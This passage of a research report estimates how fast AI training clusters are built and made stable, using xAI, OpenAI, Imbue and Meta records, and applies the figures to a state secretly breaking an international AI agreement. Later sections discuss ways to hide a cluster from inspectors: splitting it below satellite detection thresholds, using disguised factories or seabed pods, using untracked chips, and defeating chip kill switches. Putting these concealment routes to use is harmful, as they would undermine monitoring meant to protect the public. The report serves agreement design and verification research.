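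| JUPITER | Contract, Oct 2023 | May 2024, one test rack | 7 | About 24,000 GPUs after 23 months |
| Isambard-AI | Funding, Nov 2023 | May 2024, 168 GPUs | 6 | 5,448 GPUs after 20 months |

### Where state backing helped and where it hurt

State support helped most clearly before construction. VNET announced its agreement with the Ulanqab city government in the same month that crews began clearing the land, and the Abu Dhabi site went from launch to clearing in a few weeks. At Horinger, crews demolished villages to make room for the site. Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume*, relaying CNN, describes public opposition to data centers in China as nonexistent, though some residents had to move. In the United States, by contrast, work on Abilene's first substation began two years before the land clearing, and xAI is still in court over its turbines. Build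 times measured from land clearing leave out most of this advantage. The advantage may not exist everywhere, since a GovAI report cited in ChinAI's *China's Compute Year in Review* found that the United States, rather than the Emirates, has structural advantages in data center construction.

State involvement has made chips harder to get. Chinese regulators have told new data center projects with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips, according to a Reuters report cited in Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. Private Chinese companies face conflicting rules on Nvidia's H200. Regulators require Chinese buyers to use it only inside China, while Beijing has told the country's technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only abroad, Tom's Hardware reported. While touring data centers in May 2026, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang urged the builders to "persist in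 self-reliance", according to Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026).

A government in a hurry could suspend its own tender rules and its preference for domestic chips, but it would still depend on the United States for export licenses. If it didn't have enough chips, it would have to wait for them, however quickly it could clear land and connect power.

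## From the first racks to a stable training run

A builder with powered data halls and enough chips can have part of a cluster training within weeks. Getting one job to run steadily on the whole cluster takes longer, and the large builders have published hardly any dates for reaching that point. The best evidence comes from a small company's detailed account of setting up about 4,000 GPUs and from failure counts on Meta's much larger clusters.

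### The steps of bring-up

Bring-up is the work of installing, cabling, testing and repairing the hardware until a large training job runs stably.

| Step | What crews do | Smallest unit they can do it on |
|---|---|---|
| Placement and cabling | Roll in racks and connect power, coolant and network | One rack |
| Cooling check | Look for leaks and watch temperatures under load | One rack |
| Firmware alignment | Put matching versions of all software on every machine | One server |
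| Burn-in | Run the chips hard so that weak parts fail early | One server |
| Network test | Push data through every link at once | One hall, then the whole network |
| Repair | Replace faulty parts and test again | One part |
| Small jobs | Train on some of the healthy servers | A few servers |
| Full job | Train on everything | The whole cluster |

Crews can do most of this in batches. Technicians can burn in the servers in one hall while electricians finish the next, and working machines can run small jobs while broken ones wait for parts. Only the final network test and the full job need the whole cluster. The links between halls carry their full load only when all the halls send data at once, so tests of single halls can miss a mistake in the connections between them. A job on 1,000 GPUs can also run for hours without trouble when a job on 100,000 equally reliable GPUs would stop every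 few minutes.

Firmware, the software built into each device, is partly an exception. Crews install it one machine at a time, but upgrading only half of a cluster can cause problems in the system that manages the network.

### Imbue's 4,088 GPUs

*From bare metal to a 70B model*, published by the AI company Imbue in 2024, describes how the company set up 511 servers with eight H100s each. A small team used them to train a model with 70 billion parameters.

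About 10 percent of the servers failed to boot, mostly because of physical faults such as miswired cables, broken power supplies and missing parts. When the engineers tested each server under a real training load, they found loose internal cables in about a quarter of them. The cables ran between the casing and the GPUs, so anyone working on the GPUs could knock them out of place. To fix some other GPU errors, technicians had to slide a 200-pound server out of its rack, remove the GPUs and put them back in.

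The network was harder. At first its management software could not detect any of the 320 switches, because a design error in the top layer had split the network into eight, with no route between them. After crews rewired it, almost every switch port reported high temperatures because gaps between the switches were letting hot air flow back to the front. Then many links began to fail intermittently, but only when they carried traffic. Imbue's engineers eventually wrote a program to send as much data as possible through every port at once. Most ports exceeded 97 percent of their theoretical capacity, some switches crashed, and the engineers disabled whatever had failed until someone could repair it.

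Imbue was already training on 100 to 200 servers at a time during the network repairs, so up to two fifths of the cluster was in use before the rest was ready. Imbue doesn't date the separate steps and says only that it trained the model "in the span of a few months", so its account is much better evidence of what goes wrong than of how long the fixes take. A builder with more staff and experience from an earlier cluster would presumably avoid some of these mistakes.

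A cluster can also run, but far too slowly. In Imbue's experience, a dead switch could cut training speed to less than a tenth of normal, and one misconfigured server could cut it to 30 percent. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for clusters, cites measurements in which slowdowns from network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average. Slowdowns from faulty hardware can last much longer. Slowdowns are harder to find than crashes because every part still seems to work.

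Imbue's rule of thumb is that about 3 percent of the machines in a cluster with the newest hardware break every week, or roughly 13 percent a month. IBM reported 2 to 5 percent a month for its own clusters, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). The two companies may define a failure differently, but new hardware probably explains part of the gap. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), about language models trained on a brand-new cluster, also says that the cluster's newness made faulty GPUs more likely.

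The same few machines cause most of the trouble, so Imbue built up a set of servers it knew to be reliable. It recommends having 10 to 20 percent more machines than a run needs. For a run on 100,000 GPUs, that would mean another 10,000 to 20,000 GPUs.

### Failure rates on Meta's clusters

Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days. Of these, 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused 78 percent of the unexpected ones. Meta still spent more than 90 percent of the time on effective training, largely because its software could restart the job automatically, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Failures had taken up 56 percent of the training time for OPT-175B, an earlier Meta model, according to *ReviveMoE*.

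Larger jobs fail more often, though not always in proportion to their size. *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta figures of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs and 2.7 hours for the Llama 3 job. The Llama 3 job was 16 times as large but failed only about three times as often, so its hardware must have been more reliable per GPU.

Meta has since reduced interruptions further. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. That is about 40 percent below Llama 3's rate of about 3.8, calculated with eight GPUs per server. The newer job spent 95 to 97 percent of its time on effective training.

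The same method worked badly at 100,000 GPUs, because every failure still stopped the whole job:

Effective training time = (time between failures − recovery time) ÷ time between failures

Meta measured a failure every 18 minutes at this scale, and each recovery took up to 10 minutes:

(18 − 10) ÷ 18 = 44 percent

With 44 percent effective time, 100,000 GPUs do as much work as 44,000 that never fail. The 32,000-GPU job did the work of about 31,000, so tripling the cluster increased the work done by only about 40 percent. Recovery was slow partly because the GPUs had to reconnect to one another, which took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

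The 18-minute figure is also worse than the smaller job's interruption rate would suggest. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, a cluster of 12,500 servers should be interrupted about every 50 minutes. Meta may not yet have removed the bad machines from the larger cluster, or it may have counted failures differently.

When a GPU fails, Meta's solution restarts only the group of GPUs that holds the same copy of the model, and the other groups continue. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall to three minutes and raised effective training time to 80 percent. Meta tested the effect on model quality with only 256 GPUs, found no significant harm, and extrapolated from that.

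Some faults don't stop the job. In silent data corruption, a chip produces a wrong number without reporting an error. Meta traced 37 interruptions from this and other numerical problems to seven servers, and finding the cause took from several hours to several days. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports Google's estimate that it had such an event every week or two while training its Gemini models. The paper adds that training can expose defects that the manufacturer's stress tests would miss, so burn-in is unlikely to catch them all.

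ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, reached 97 percent effective time on 9,600 GPUs over three months. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that the company detected 38,236 explicit failures in that period, or about 420 a day. If every failure had stopped this job, recovery would have had to average about six seconds to reach 97 percent, so most of the failures must have been harmless or have affected other jobs.

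Builders have also become much faster at finding the faulty server. When a job on 48 servers failed, Imbue would split them into six groups of eight, run a small job on each group, and then repeat with eight groups of six. The server in the failing group both times was probably the bad one. Meta's newer tool analyzes a job on 32,000 GPUs in less than five seconds. In tests with about 1,500 deliberate failures, it identified the right server 97.8 percent of the time, though those jobs used only hundreds of GPUs each.

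### GB200 racks in 2025

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 made bring-up harder because copper connections join all the GPUs in the liquid-cooled rack. In late 2024, Data Center Dynamics relayed a report that the chips were overheating in these racks and that Nvidia had asked suppliers to change the design several times. By May 2025, suppliers had reportedly solved enough problems to speed up production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating*. The problems included leaks, software bugs and faulty connections between chips.

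The racks that suppliers could ship were still not reliable enough for the largest jobs. On 20 August 2025, Patel and Nishball wrote in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that nobody had yet completed a large training run on GB200 racks. The copper connections remained unreliable even after long burn-in, and the tools for diagnosing them were poor. Patel and Nishball expected the industry to fix these problems quickly.

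They seem to have been right. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 that December, NVIDIA's Eassa wrote in *As AI Grows More Complex, Model Builders Rely on NVIDIA* that OpenAI had used both GB200 racks and the older generation of chips to train and run it. By the following spring, NVIDIA claimed that the first cluster of 100,000 GPUs in GB200 racks, which it had brought online with OpenAI, had completed several large training runs and set a new standard for reliability. NVIDIA published no failure rate to support this, so it is hard to say how much more reliable the racks had become.

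Tom's Hardware reported in 2025 that the transition to the next version, the GB300, was going smoothly, although GB200 racks in data centers were still leaking coolant. The GB300's easier start may help explain why SpaceX counted 64 days for its GB300 cluster at Colossus 2, compared with 91 for the GB200 cluster before it, but the crews had also gained experience.

### Three weeks in Memphis and three months in Abilene

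According to Epoch AI, Colossus grew from 25,000 H100e on 11 August 2024 to 100,000 on 2 September. The extra 75,000 GPUs would fill about 9,400 servers. At Imbue's rates, about 940 of these would have failed to boot and 2,300 would have had loose cables, so technicians would have had to fix up to 150 servers a day for 22 days. xAI's suppliers delivered finished racks, so they probably found many of the faults at their factories. Even so, many servers could still have been broken on the day Musk called the cluster online.

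The date of the first stable job on all 100,000 GPUs is unknown. On 28 October 2024, NVIDIA reported that the network was sustaining 95 percent data throughput, compared with 60 percent for standard Ethernet, while xAI trained a very large Grok model. This figure measures only the performance of the network, which NVIDIA sells, not effective training time. If that job used most of the cluster, xAI needed between 61 and 117 days from the first rack to reach that point, compared with 19 days for its first small job.

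Epoch AI judged that three months were enough to fill Building 1 at Abilene with 50,000 GPUs, or about 694 GB200 racks, which requires installing about seven or eight racks a day. Oracle averaged more than twice that rate in the summer of 2026, so three months was ample for installation alone. It is less certain that this was enough time to make the racks reliable. Patel and Nishball made their gloomy assessment in August 2025, in the middle of this period. Late September is therefore plausible for a full building but probably too early for a stable run on all of it.

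### Colossus 1 changes hands

On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced an agreement to use all of Colossus 1. It promised access "within the month", according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that xAI would keep working on Colossus 2.

If Anthropic got what it was promised, the whole cluster changed hands in less than four weeks. Epoch AI assumes Anthropic was using the site by 1 June, based only on the wording of the announcement. The contract suggests a slower handover. SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted in Willison (2026), says Anthropic's capacity would increase through May and June at a reduced fee, before a full fee of $1.25 billion a month. Some of that increase was at Colossus 2, where an Anthropic executive expected to add GB200s throughout June, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX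 Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*.

SpaceX's revenue is indirect evidence that the handover went ahead. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company's new cloud agreements brought in $1.6 billion in the second quarter. Two months at Anthropic's full fee would have been $2.5 billion, so Anthropic was probably paying for a lot of capacity by the end of June. However, some of the money may have come from other customers, and Anthropic may have been paying for GPUs it wasn't using yet.

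Neither company seems to have confirmed when Anthropic ran its first job at Colossus 1, when it received the last GPUs, or how much its engineers had prepared before the announcement. Anthropic said it would use the capacity to serve its paying subscribers, and it is unclear whether it has also trained anything there. Answering users' questions requires many small, separate jobs, so each group of servers can start as soon as it works. A new tenant that wanted to train one model on the whole cluster would have to install its own software and test it at full scale, which could take longer. xAI had already been running the machines for well over a year, so Anthropic didn't have to wait for anyone to find faults such as loose cables.

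The deal has grown since. According to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, Anthropic expected to have all the contracted capacity by December 2026. That date covers agreements signed as late as October, so it doesn't mean the handover of Colossus 1 took seven months.

### From a working cluster to a finished model

The record allows only rough intervals between a working cluster and a finished model.

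| Model | Cluster in use | Evidence about the model | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | Colossus, 100,000 GPUs, 2 September 2024 | Presented in February 2025 | 5 to 6 months |
| GPT-5.5 | Abilene, Building 1, 26 September 2025 | Finished by 29 April 2026 | At most 215 days |
| Grok 5 | Colossus 2, first cluster, 19 October 2025 | Still in training on 20 May 2026 | More than 213 days |

The count for Grok 3 starts when the full cluster was reportedly online. xAI's first job had begun in July, about seven months before the presentation. Those seven months include the time xAI spent enlarging the cluster, and may also include some weeks between the end of training and the presentation.

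The GPT-5.5 date comes from OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which says OpenAI trained the model at Abilene on GB200 systems. It doesn't specify whether this included pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, or only the later stages. If OpenAI did the pretraining elsewhere, the 215 days are not the time it takes to produce a model from scratch.

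The interval may have been shorter. The 100,000-GPU cluster that NVIDIA described was probably the first two buildings at Abilene, which hold about 50,000 GPUs each. Building 2 came into full use around 24 December 2025, so if OpenAI's large runs needed both buildings, it completed several of them in about four months.

The prospectus of 20 May 2026 says only that SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2. SpaceX may have waited for the second cluster, which was ready around 6 April. If so, the run was at most about six weeks old by the prospectus date, and xAI and SpaceX spent most of the 213 days on other models or on enlarging the site.

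## How long a state in breakout would need to assemble a cluster

A state that already holds enough chips would need from a few hours to almost three years to assemble a cluster of 100,000 H100e. The time depends mostly on where the chips are and on what buildings and electricity the state has when it decides to break out. With a working cluster, it could start almost at once. If the chips are scattered, it would need about two to seven months with a powered hall, four to nine months with an empty factory, and at least 14 months with open land. These figures are calculated from commercial builds, since nobody has recorded a real breakout.

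### The model

Before racks can go in, a builder needs a hall, electricity, cooling and chips. It can work on all four at once, so only the slowest one counts:

Assembly time = the longest of (hall, power, cooling, gathering the chips) + installation and bring-up

The count of days starts when the state decides to break out, so any step it finished earlier adds no time. Preparation ends when the first hall is ready for racks, because crews can prepare the other halls while technicians fill the first.

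At Colossus, more than 100 MW of turbines were on site 49 days after construction started, but the first racks arrived only after about 70 days. A neighboring power plant with spare capacity would have saved little or no time, because the hall still wasn't ready.

Installation and bring-up took 61 days at Colossus if the cluster could run a large job when Musk called it online, or up to 117 days if it could do so only by the time of NVIDIA's October 2024 report. Abilene's first building took 88 to 117 days from first racks to full operation, so 117 days is a reasonable upper figure for two quite different projects.

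### Four starting positions for 100,000 H100e

| What the state has | Low | Basis | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working cluster | Under a day | Meta's restarts at this scale | 56 days | Colossus, from "online" to NVIDIA's report |
| Scattered chips, powered hall | 61 days | Colossus, first rack to 100,000 GPUs | 201 days | 84 days to gather chips + 117 |
| Scattered chips, industrial shell | 131 days | Colossus: 70 + 61 | 270 days | Colossus 2's preparation, 153 + 117 |
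| Scattered chips, empty land | 427 days | Abilene's first racks, 366 + 61 | 1,007 days | Microsoft's first building in Wisconsin |

A state that already has a working cluster would not need to build one. Meta needed up to ten minutes to restart a job on about 100,000 GPUs, so a state could switch a cluster from training permitted models to training a forbidden one on the same day. The 56-day figure applies to a cluster whose hardware is installed but has never run a job of that size. Similarly, Anthropic's capacity under its contract for Colossus 1 rose until the end of June 2026, 55 days after the announcement.

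A cluster built to answer users' questions would probably be closer to the high figure, because its network may be too slow for training. DeepSeek's planned 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia could be an example. TechNode reported that the company intends to run its models on them and has no current plans to use them for training.

An agreement could deliberately slow a state in this position. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests letting groups of, for example, 128 chips keep their fast internal connections while limiting the links between groups to the bandwidth needed for user traffic. A site with 100,000 chips would have 782 such groups. To train one large model across them, the state would have to rebuild most of the network, so it would need closer to the 61 days than the few hours.

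The figures for scattered chips and a powered hall are less certain, because no one is known to have collected 100,000 GPUs from other data centers. The low figure assumes that trucks start arriving immediately and keep up with the installers, who would need about 26 racks a day. The high figure allows 84 days for collecting the chips, which is the upper end of the 8 to 12 weeks that buyers reportedly waited for new H100s in spring 2024. Collecting chips that the state already controls shouldn't take longer than buying new ones, so 84 days is an upper limit, though a loose one.

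A state that gathered enough chips would also need a network to connect them. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites a reference design in which 8,192 GPUs need 256 switches to connect the servers and another 36 to connect those switches to one another. A state that combined twenty clusters of 5,000 GPUs would already have most of the switches that connect the servers, but not the upper layers that join all 100,000 GPUs into one network. Unless it had stored those upper-layer switches and their cables, it would have to wait for them even after all its chips were in the data hall.

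If the state started with an industrial shell, gathering the chips would probably add no time, because crews would need 70 to 153 days to prepare the building anyway. The high total of 270 days combines the slow preparation of one site with the slow bring-up of another, so it is longer than the 233 days that Colossus 2 took. Epoch AI's default of 150 days for fitting out a finished shell falls between the low and high totals.

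For a new build, the low figure combines Abilene's earliest possible date for first racks with xAI's speed at installing them. It assumes that the grid connection is ready or that turbines are available. A government would struggle to speed up construction much by demanding longer hours, because thousands of people already worked on the first two Abilene buildings 24 hours a day, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. The high figure is probably too high for a state in a hurry, because Microsoft wasn't racing to meet a deadline in Wisconsin and its first building there had 369 MW. VNET's 616 days to reach 221 MW in Ulanqab may be a better guide to a build at an ordinary pace.

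The power needed also depends on the type of chip. The 139 MW of IT power is for H100s. At Abilene's ratio of power to computing capacity, newer Nvidia chips would need only about 81 MW for the same capacity. At the ratio in Epoch AI's data for Horinger, Huawei chips would need about 210 MW, so a Chinese builder limited to domestic chips would have to prepare about 50% more power and cooling than xAI did.

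Cost is unlikely to determine how quickly a large state could assemble a cluster. Epoch AI estimates a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. At the remaining $14 billion per gigawatt, the land, building, power and cooling for 100,000 H100s would cost about $1.7 billion.

### A gigawatt cluster

A gigawatt of facility power can run roughly 330,000 recent Nvidia GPUs, equivalent to 840,000 H100s, assuming Colossus 2's ratios and a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.4.

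| What the state has | Time to 1 GW of facility power | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered chips, powered halls | 107 to 237 days | 3,100 GPUs a day (Colossus 2) or 1,400 (Abilene) |
| Existing warehouse | 402 to 472 days | Colossus 2 |
| Empty land | 2.1 to about 5 years | New Carlisle; forecast for Prometheus |

The table doesn't include time for gathering the chips or for making a job stable at that size.

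Adding the 70 days of preparation in Memphis to the 107 days of installation would give 177 days to assemble a cluster in an existing warehouse. That is hard to believe, because crews would have to add 6.7 MW of IT power every day from the first rack onward. SpaceX's best recorded rate was 6.5 MW a day over ten weeks, and it reached that rate more than a year after it began clearing the land at Colossus 2.

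Few states could attempt the faster routes. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the top three sites are American and have 824 to 1,037 MW of IT power. The largest of the three Chinese campuses with usable records has 221 MW. The available sites can change quickly, though. In August 2024, the largest site in Epoch AI's record, Google's in Papillion, Nebraska, had 80,000 H100e, so no site in that record had a ready-made cluster of 100,000 for a state to use.

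### Assembly time compared with training time

How much the assembly time matters depends on how long the forbidden run takes. An H100 can perform at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, half its peak for 8-bit numbers. If a run achieves 40 percent of that, 100,000 H100s perform in 100 days:

100,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds = 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations

A run on 8-bit numbers could perform twice as many operations. Assembling the cluster could take less time than a 100-day training run if the state already had a powered hall (61 days), but more than four times as long as the run if it had to build on empty land (427 days or more).

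*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed agreements, four of which set a strict limit on training: one at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The same cluster would pass those limits after about 7 hours, 3 days and 293 days. With a limit of 10²⁷, a rival would have most of a year after the last rack was in place to notice the run before it passed the limit. With a limit of 10²⁴, nearly all the warning time would be while the cluster was being assembled.

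A builder can also start training before the last rack is installed. xAI apparently ran its first job 19 days after the first rack arrived. If only 8,000 GPUs had been working by then, they would have passed 10²⁴ operations in under four days. A state that matched xAI's speed in a hall that already had power would therefore violate an agreement with that limit after about 23 days, although the full cluster would take 61.

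For some runs, the state would do better not to assemble a cluster at all. If the illustrative 30 percent penalty for splitting a cluster over 20 sites takes the form of time, a 100-day run would last 130 days on the scattered chips. Moving the chips into one hall first would take at least 61 days, for a total of 161. Gathering the chips would only pay off for runs longer than about 200 days:

61 days of assembly ÷ 0.3 = 203 days

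The calculation leaves out the time needed to connect the sites and get a distributed run working. Nobody seems to have published a figure for this at this scale. If that work took more than a month, a single hall would again be faster for the 100-day run.

### Why a state could be faster than a company

A state that took chips out of service to build its cluster would avoid the wait for new ones, which was one of the main delays in the commercial builds on record and may have held up Building 4 at Horinger. But it would also stop whatever work those chips were doing.

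Emergency powers could shorten the other steps. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that governments use faster approvals to bargain with developers, reform the queues for grid connections, and encourage production of scarce equipment. Its recommendations are for ordinary commercial construction. In an emergency, a government could go much further on approvals and grid connections, for example by ordering a utility to connect the site and cut off other customers. Koopmanschap and Barten mention smelters, paper mills and American cryptocurrency mines, some with a capacity of up to 500 MW. A single 500 MW mine would have more than twice the electricity that 100,000 H100s need.

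xAI's 131 days already reflect most of the time savings that emergency powers would bring, because the company ran turbines without permits and didn't wait for the federal power agency's vote. Subtracting permit delays from that figure would therefore be a mistake. Emergency powers would save more time for builders who had to wait, such as Microsoft in San Antonio or Oracle in New Mexico.

Preparation before the decision to break out is harder to account for, because it could cut the time for almost any step to zero. A state could build a large hall for permitted work and give it more power and network capacity than that work needs. It could also store turbines and mobile chillers, or train crews on a smaller cluster. None of this would necessarily break an agreement that limits only training. China has an estimated 24 GW of data center capacity, so it almost certainly has enough powered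 floor space for 100,000 GPUs somewhere.

Most of that space was probably not designed for dense AI racks. With one server per rack, 100,000 GPUs would fill 12,500 racks, eight times as many as in Memphis, which would slow installation.

### Why it could be slower

Sanctions would delay a state most if they cut off the mobile turbines, chillers and factory-built racks that made the fast builds possible. A state with an empty factory but no turbines or spare power would have to wait for a grid connection. That took 372 days at Colossus, and testing the cluster afterward could take up to 56 more days.

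A state under sanctions would also lose access to spare parts and the manufacturers' engineers. If its machines failed at IBM's rate of 2 to 5 percent a month and it could repair none of them, it would lose about 10 to 23 percent over five months, roughly the time needed to fill a powered hall and train for 100 days. In practice, technicians could fix many faults by swapping parts between broken machines, but the state would still need to start with more than 100,000 chips or accept a smaller cluster by the end.

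Moving the hardware would break some of it. No good figure exists for how much, but Imbue's experience with new servers gives a sense of the repair work. About 10 percent failed to boot, and about a quarter had loose cables. At those rates, a cluster of 12,500 servers would need up to 4,375 repairs, or 72 a day for 61 days. Servers that technicians had removed in a hurry and sent by truck could easily have more faults. Chips from many owners would also be different models running different software, and the slowest ones would hold back the rest.

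An agreement might make the chips useless to a state that seized them. Several of the proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include kill switches, or licenses that a chip needs to keep working. The state would have to defeat these protections before using the chips, and commercial builds provide no data on how long that would take.

Secrecy would slow nearly every step. Dozens of turbines and more than a hundred chillers are easy to see from above, so a secret builder couldn't build the way xAI did. It might have to spread deliveries over more months, use fewer workers, and draw power from an existing industrial site. A state that breaks out openly avoids these delays, but its rivals can start responding on the first day.

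### Hidden and underwater clusters

A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e would be difficult but not impossible to build, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They find that satellites can reliably spot facilities above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100e, when nobody tries to hide them. They think actively concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e can't be ruled out. The 10 MW figure comes from a single study, in which a computer program recognized every data center in its sample above that size and missed all four below it.

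Cooling equipment usually gives a data center away. A hall for 10,000 H100e needs only about 2,000 square meters, and a row of large cooling towers looks odd beside such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite American survey data in which 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller buildings. The old Electrolux factory in Memphis has about 73,000 square meters and already had a cooling tower. An empty factory therefore lets a state build quickly and hides the cluster fairly well, at least until the turbines and extra chillers arrive.

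Splitting the cluster would make detection harder. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s would each need just under 10 MW of facility power, at the limit where satellite detection becomes unreliable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) names decentralized training as a challenge for inspectors looking for undeclared clusters. It suggests also checking the records of data center suppliers, because the sites need many specialized components besides chips.

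There may be enough untracked chips for a hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten write that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. That is roughly ten times as many as a 100,000-chip cluster needs, though nothing suggests that one state holds them all. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its data covered sites with only 44 percent of global AI computing capacity.

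Teague and colleagues examined whether a cluster could be hidden on the seabed. They estimate that 100,000 H100e would need 150 to 200 MW and 75 to 100 sealed pods of 2 MW each. No one has independently verified a fully underwater pod that large. Power and cooling seem manageable. Repairs are the main problem, because with current designs crews can't replace a failed part without raising the whole pod. If parts failed as often as in Meta's Llama 3 run, an underwater cluster would need a lot of spare capacity.

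The construction would also be conspicuous. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar pressure vessels, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables. Teague and colleagues expect severe delays but give no build time. They conclude that underground sites and disguised industrial buildings are easier. A state that wants a hidden cluster soon would therefore look for a factory, as xAI did.

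### What studies of agreements assume about time

The clearest use of the commercial record is a proposal by Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, for how much notice a country should give before withdrawing from an agreement. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and is starting to build the facilities, and argues that members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. The fastest frontier data center took about four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt site would take 12, so Finke recommends four months' notice. That is shorter than most treaties require, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

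A four-month notice period is defensible if the outsider starts with an empty factory. It would need 131 days to assemble the cluster and, for example, 100 days to train, so it would finish on day 231. If the members discover the project after 42 days, the time between the first visible work in Memphis and the public announcement, and give notice that day, they are free to act on day 164, 67 days before the outsider finishes. But if the outsider starts with a powered hall, it finishes on day 161, three days before the members are free to act. Finke acknowledges that build times could shorten, and assumes that the members have no reliable way to predict or prevent the outsider's growth.

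Gan models a secret breakout from an agreement between two countries, one of them six months behind the other. Both stop advancing their AI models, but their computing capacity keeps doubling every six months. If the country behind secretly resumes on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it waits two years, it needs only 5.74 months, because it has many more chips by then. In Gan's example, monitoring is worthwhile for both countries only while the leader has at least 6.89 months to respond, so it stops being worthwhile after month 18.9 of the pause.

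The model has no step for assembling a cluster. The country that cheats resumes at full speed the day it cheats, so Gan in effect assumes its chips are already in working clusters. If the country first had to gather them in a powered hall, 61 days of assembly would raise the 5.74 months to about 7.7, and the agreement would still be worth monitoring after two years. This is a rough adjustment, and Gan describes the model's numbers as illustrative rather than estimates of real countries.

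Assembly time can also delay the country that responds. Gan's example assumes that the leader can restart immediately after it discovers the breakout. If the leader's clusters needed 56 days to run stably again, the response time would already be too short by month 12. A rule that kept both countries' chips scattered would delay both of them, and equal delays would cancel out. The rule would still make a breakout easier to detect, because inspectors are more likely to notice trucks and new cables than a forbidden job on an existing cluster.

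Consolidating chips can shorten the time a state needs to assemble a cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a system in which every chip sits in a monitored facility, where inspectors can check its work and the operator can cut the power from a single point. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes rules that would cover any set of chips with more than 16 H100e. Such rules make chips much harder to hide, but they also leave a state with a cluster it could seize and use within days if a monitored site is large and on its own territory. In that case, the limits on links between chips, or a power cutoff the state can't easily reverse, would matter a lot.

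### Is the fastest build the right planning figure?

xAI's 122 days are a reasonable planning figure for a state with chips and an empty factory, but not for any other starting position. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) wrote that the cluster was "erected from scratch in 122 days", which could lead a treaty negotiator to expect the same from a state with only land. Such a state would need about three and a half times as long even at the best recorded speeds. A state with a powered hall would need half as long.

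Even in a factory, a cluster could be built in less than 122 days. Only a handful of companies have tried to build this fast, and xAI was doing it for the first time. At SpaceX's later rate of about 3,100 GPUs a day, crews would install 100,000 GPUs in 32 days instead of 61, for a total of 102 days with the same 70 days of preparation. But Colossus may have been short of electricity at the end of the 122 days xAI counted, and anyone building in secret would probably take longer than either total.

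Designers of an agreement need to know how soon a determined state could assemble a cluster. They would be safer using the low figure for the best starting position the state could plausibly have, including one it could have prepared in secret. For a state that already has large clusters, that figure is only days. The median of 16 months for finished sites is unsuitable here because it describes what a typical company does.

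If the limit is low enough, construction time offers almost no protection. At 40 percent of peak performance, 1,600 H100s would exceed 10²⁴ operations in about 18 days. A cluster of that size can be cooled with the kind of air-cooled chillers used at hospitals and supermarkets. A state could keep the cluster in an existing building, so it would have nothing to construct when it decided to break out.
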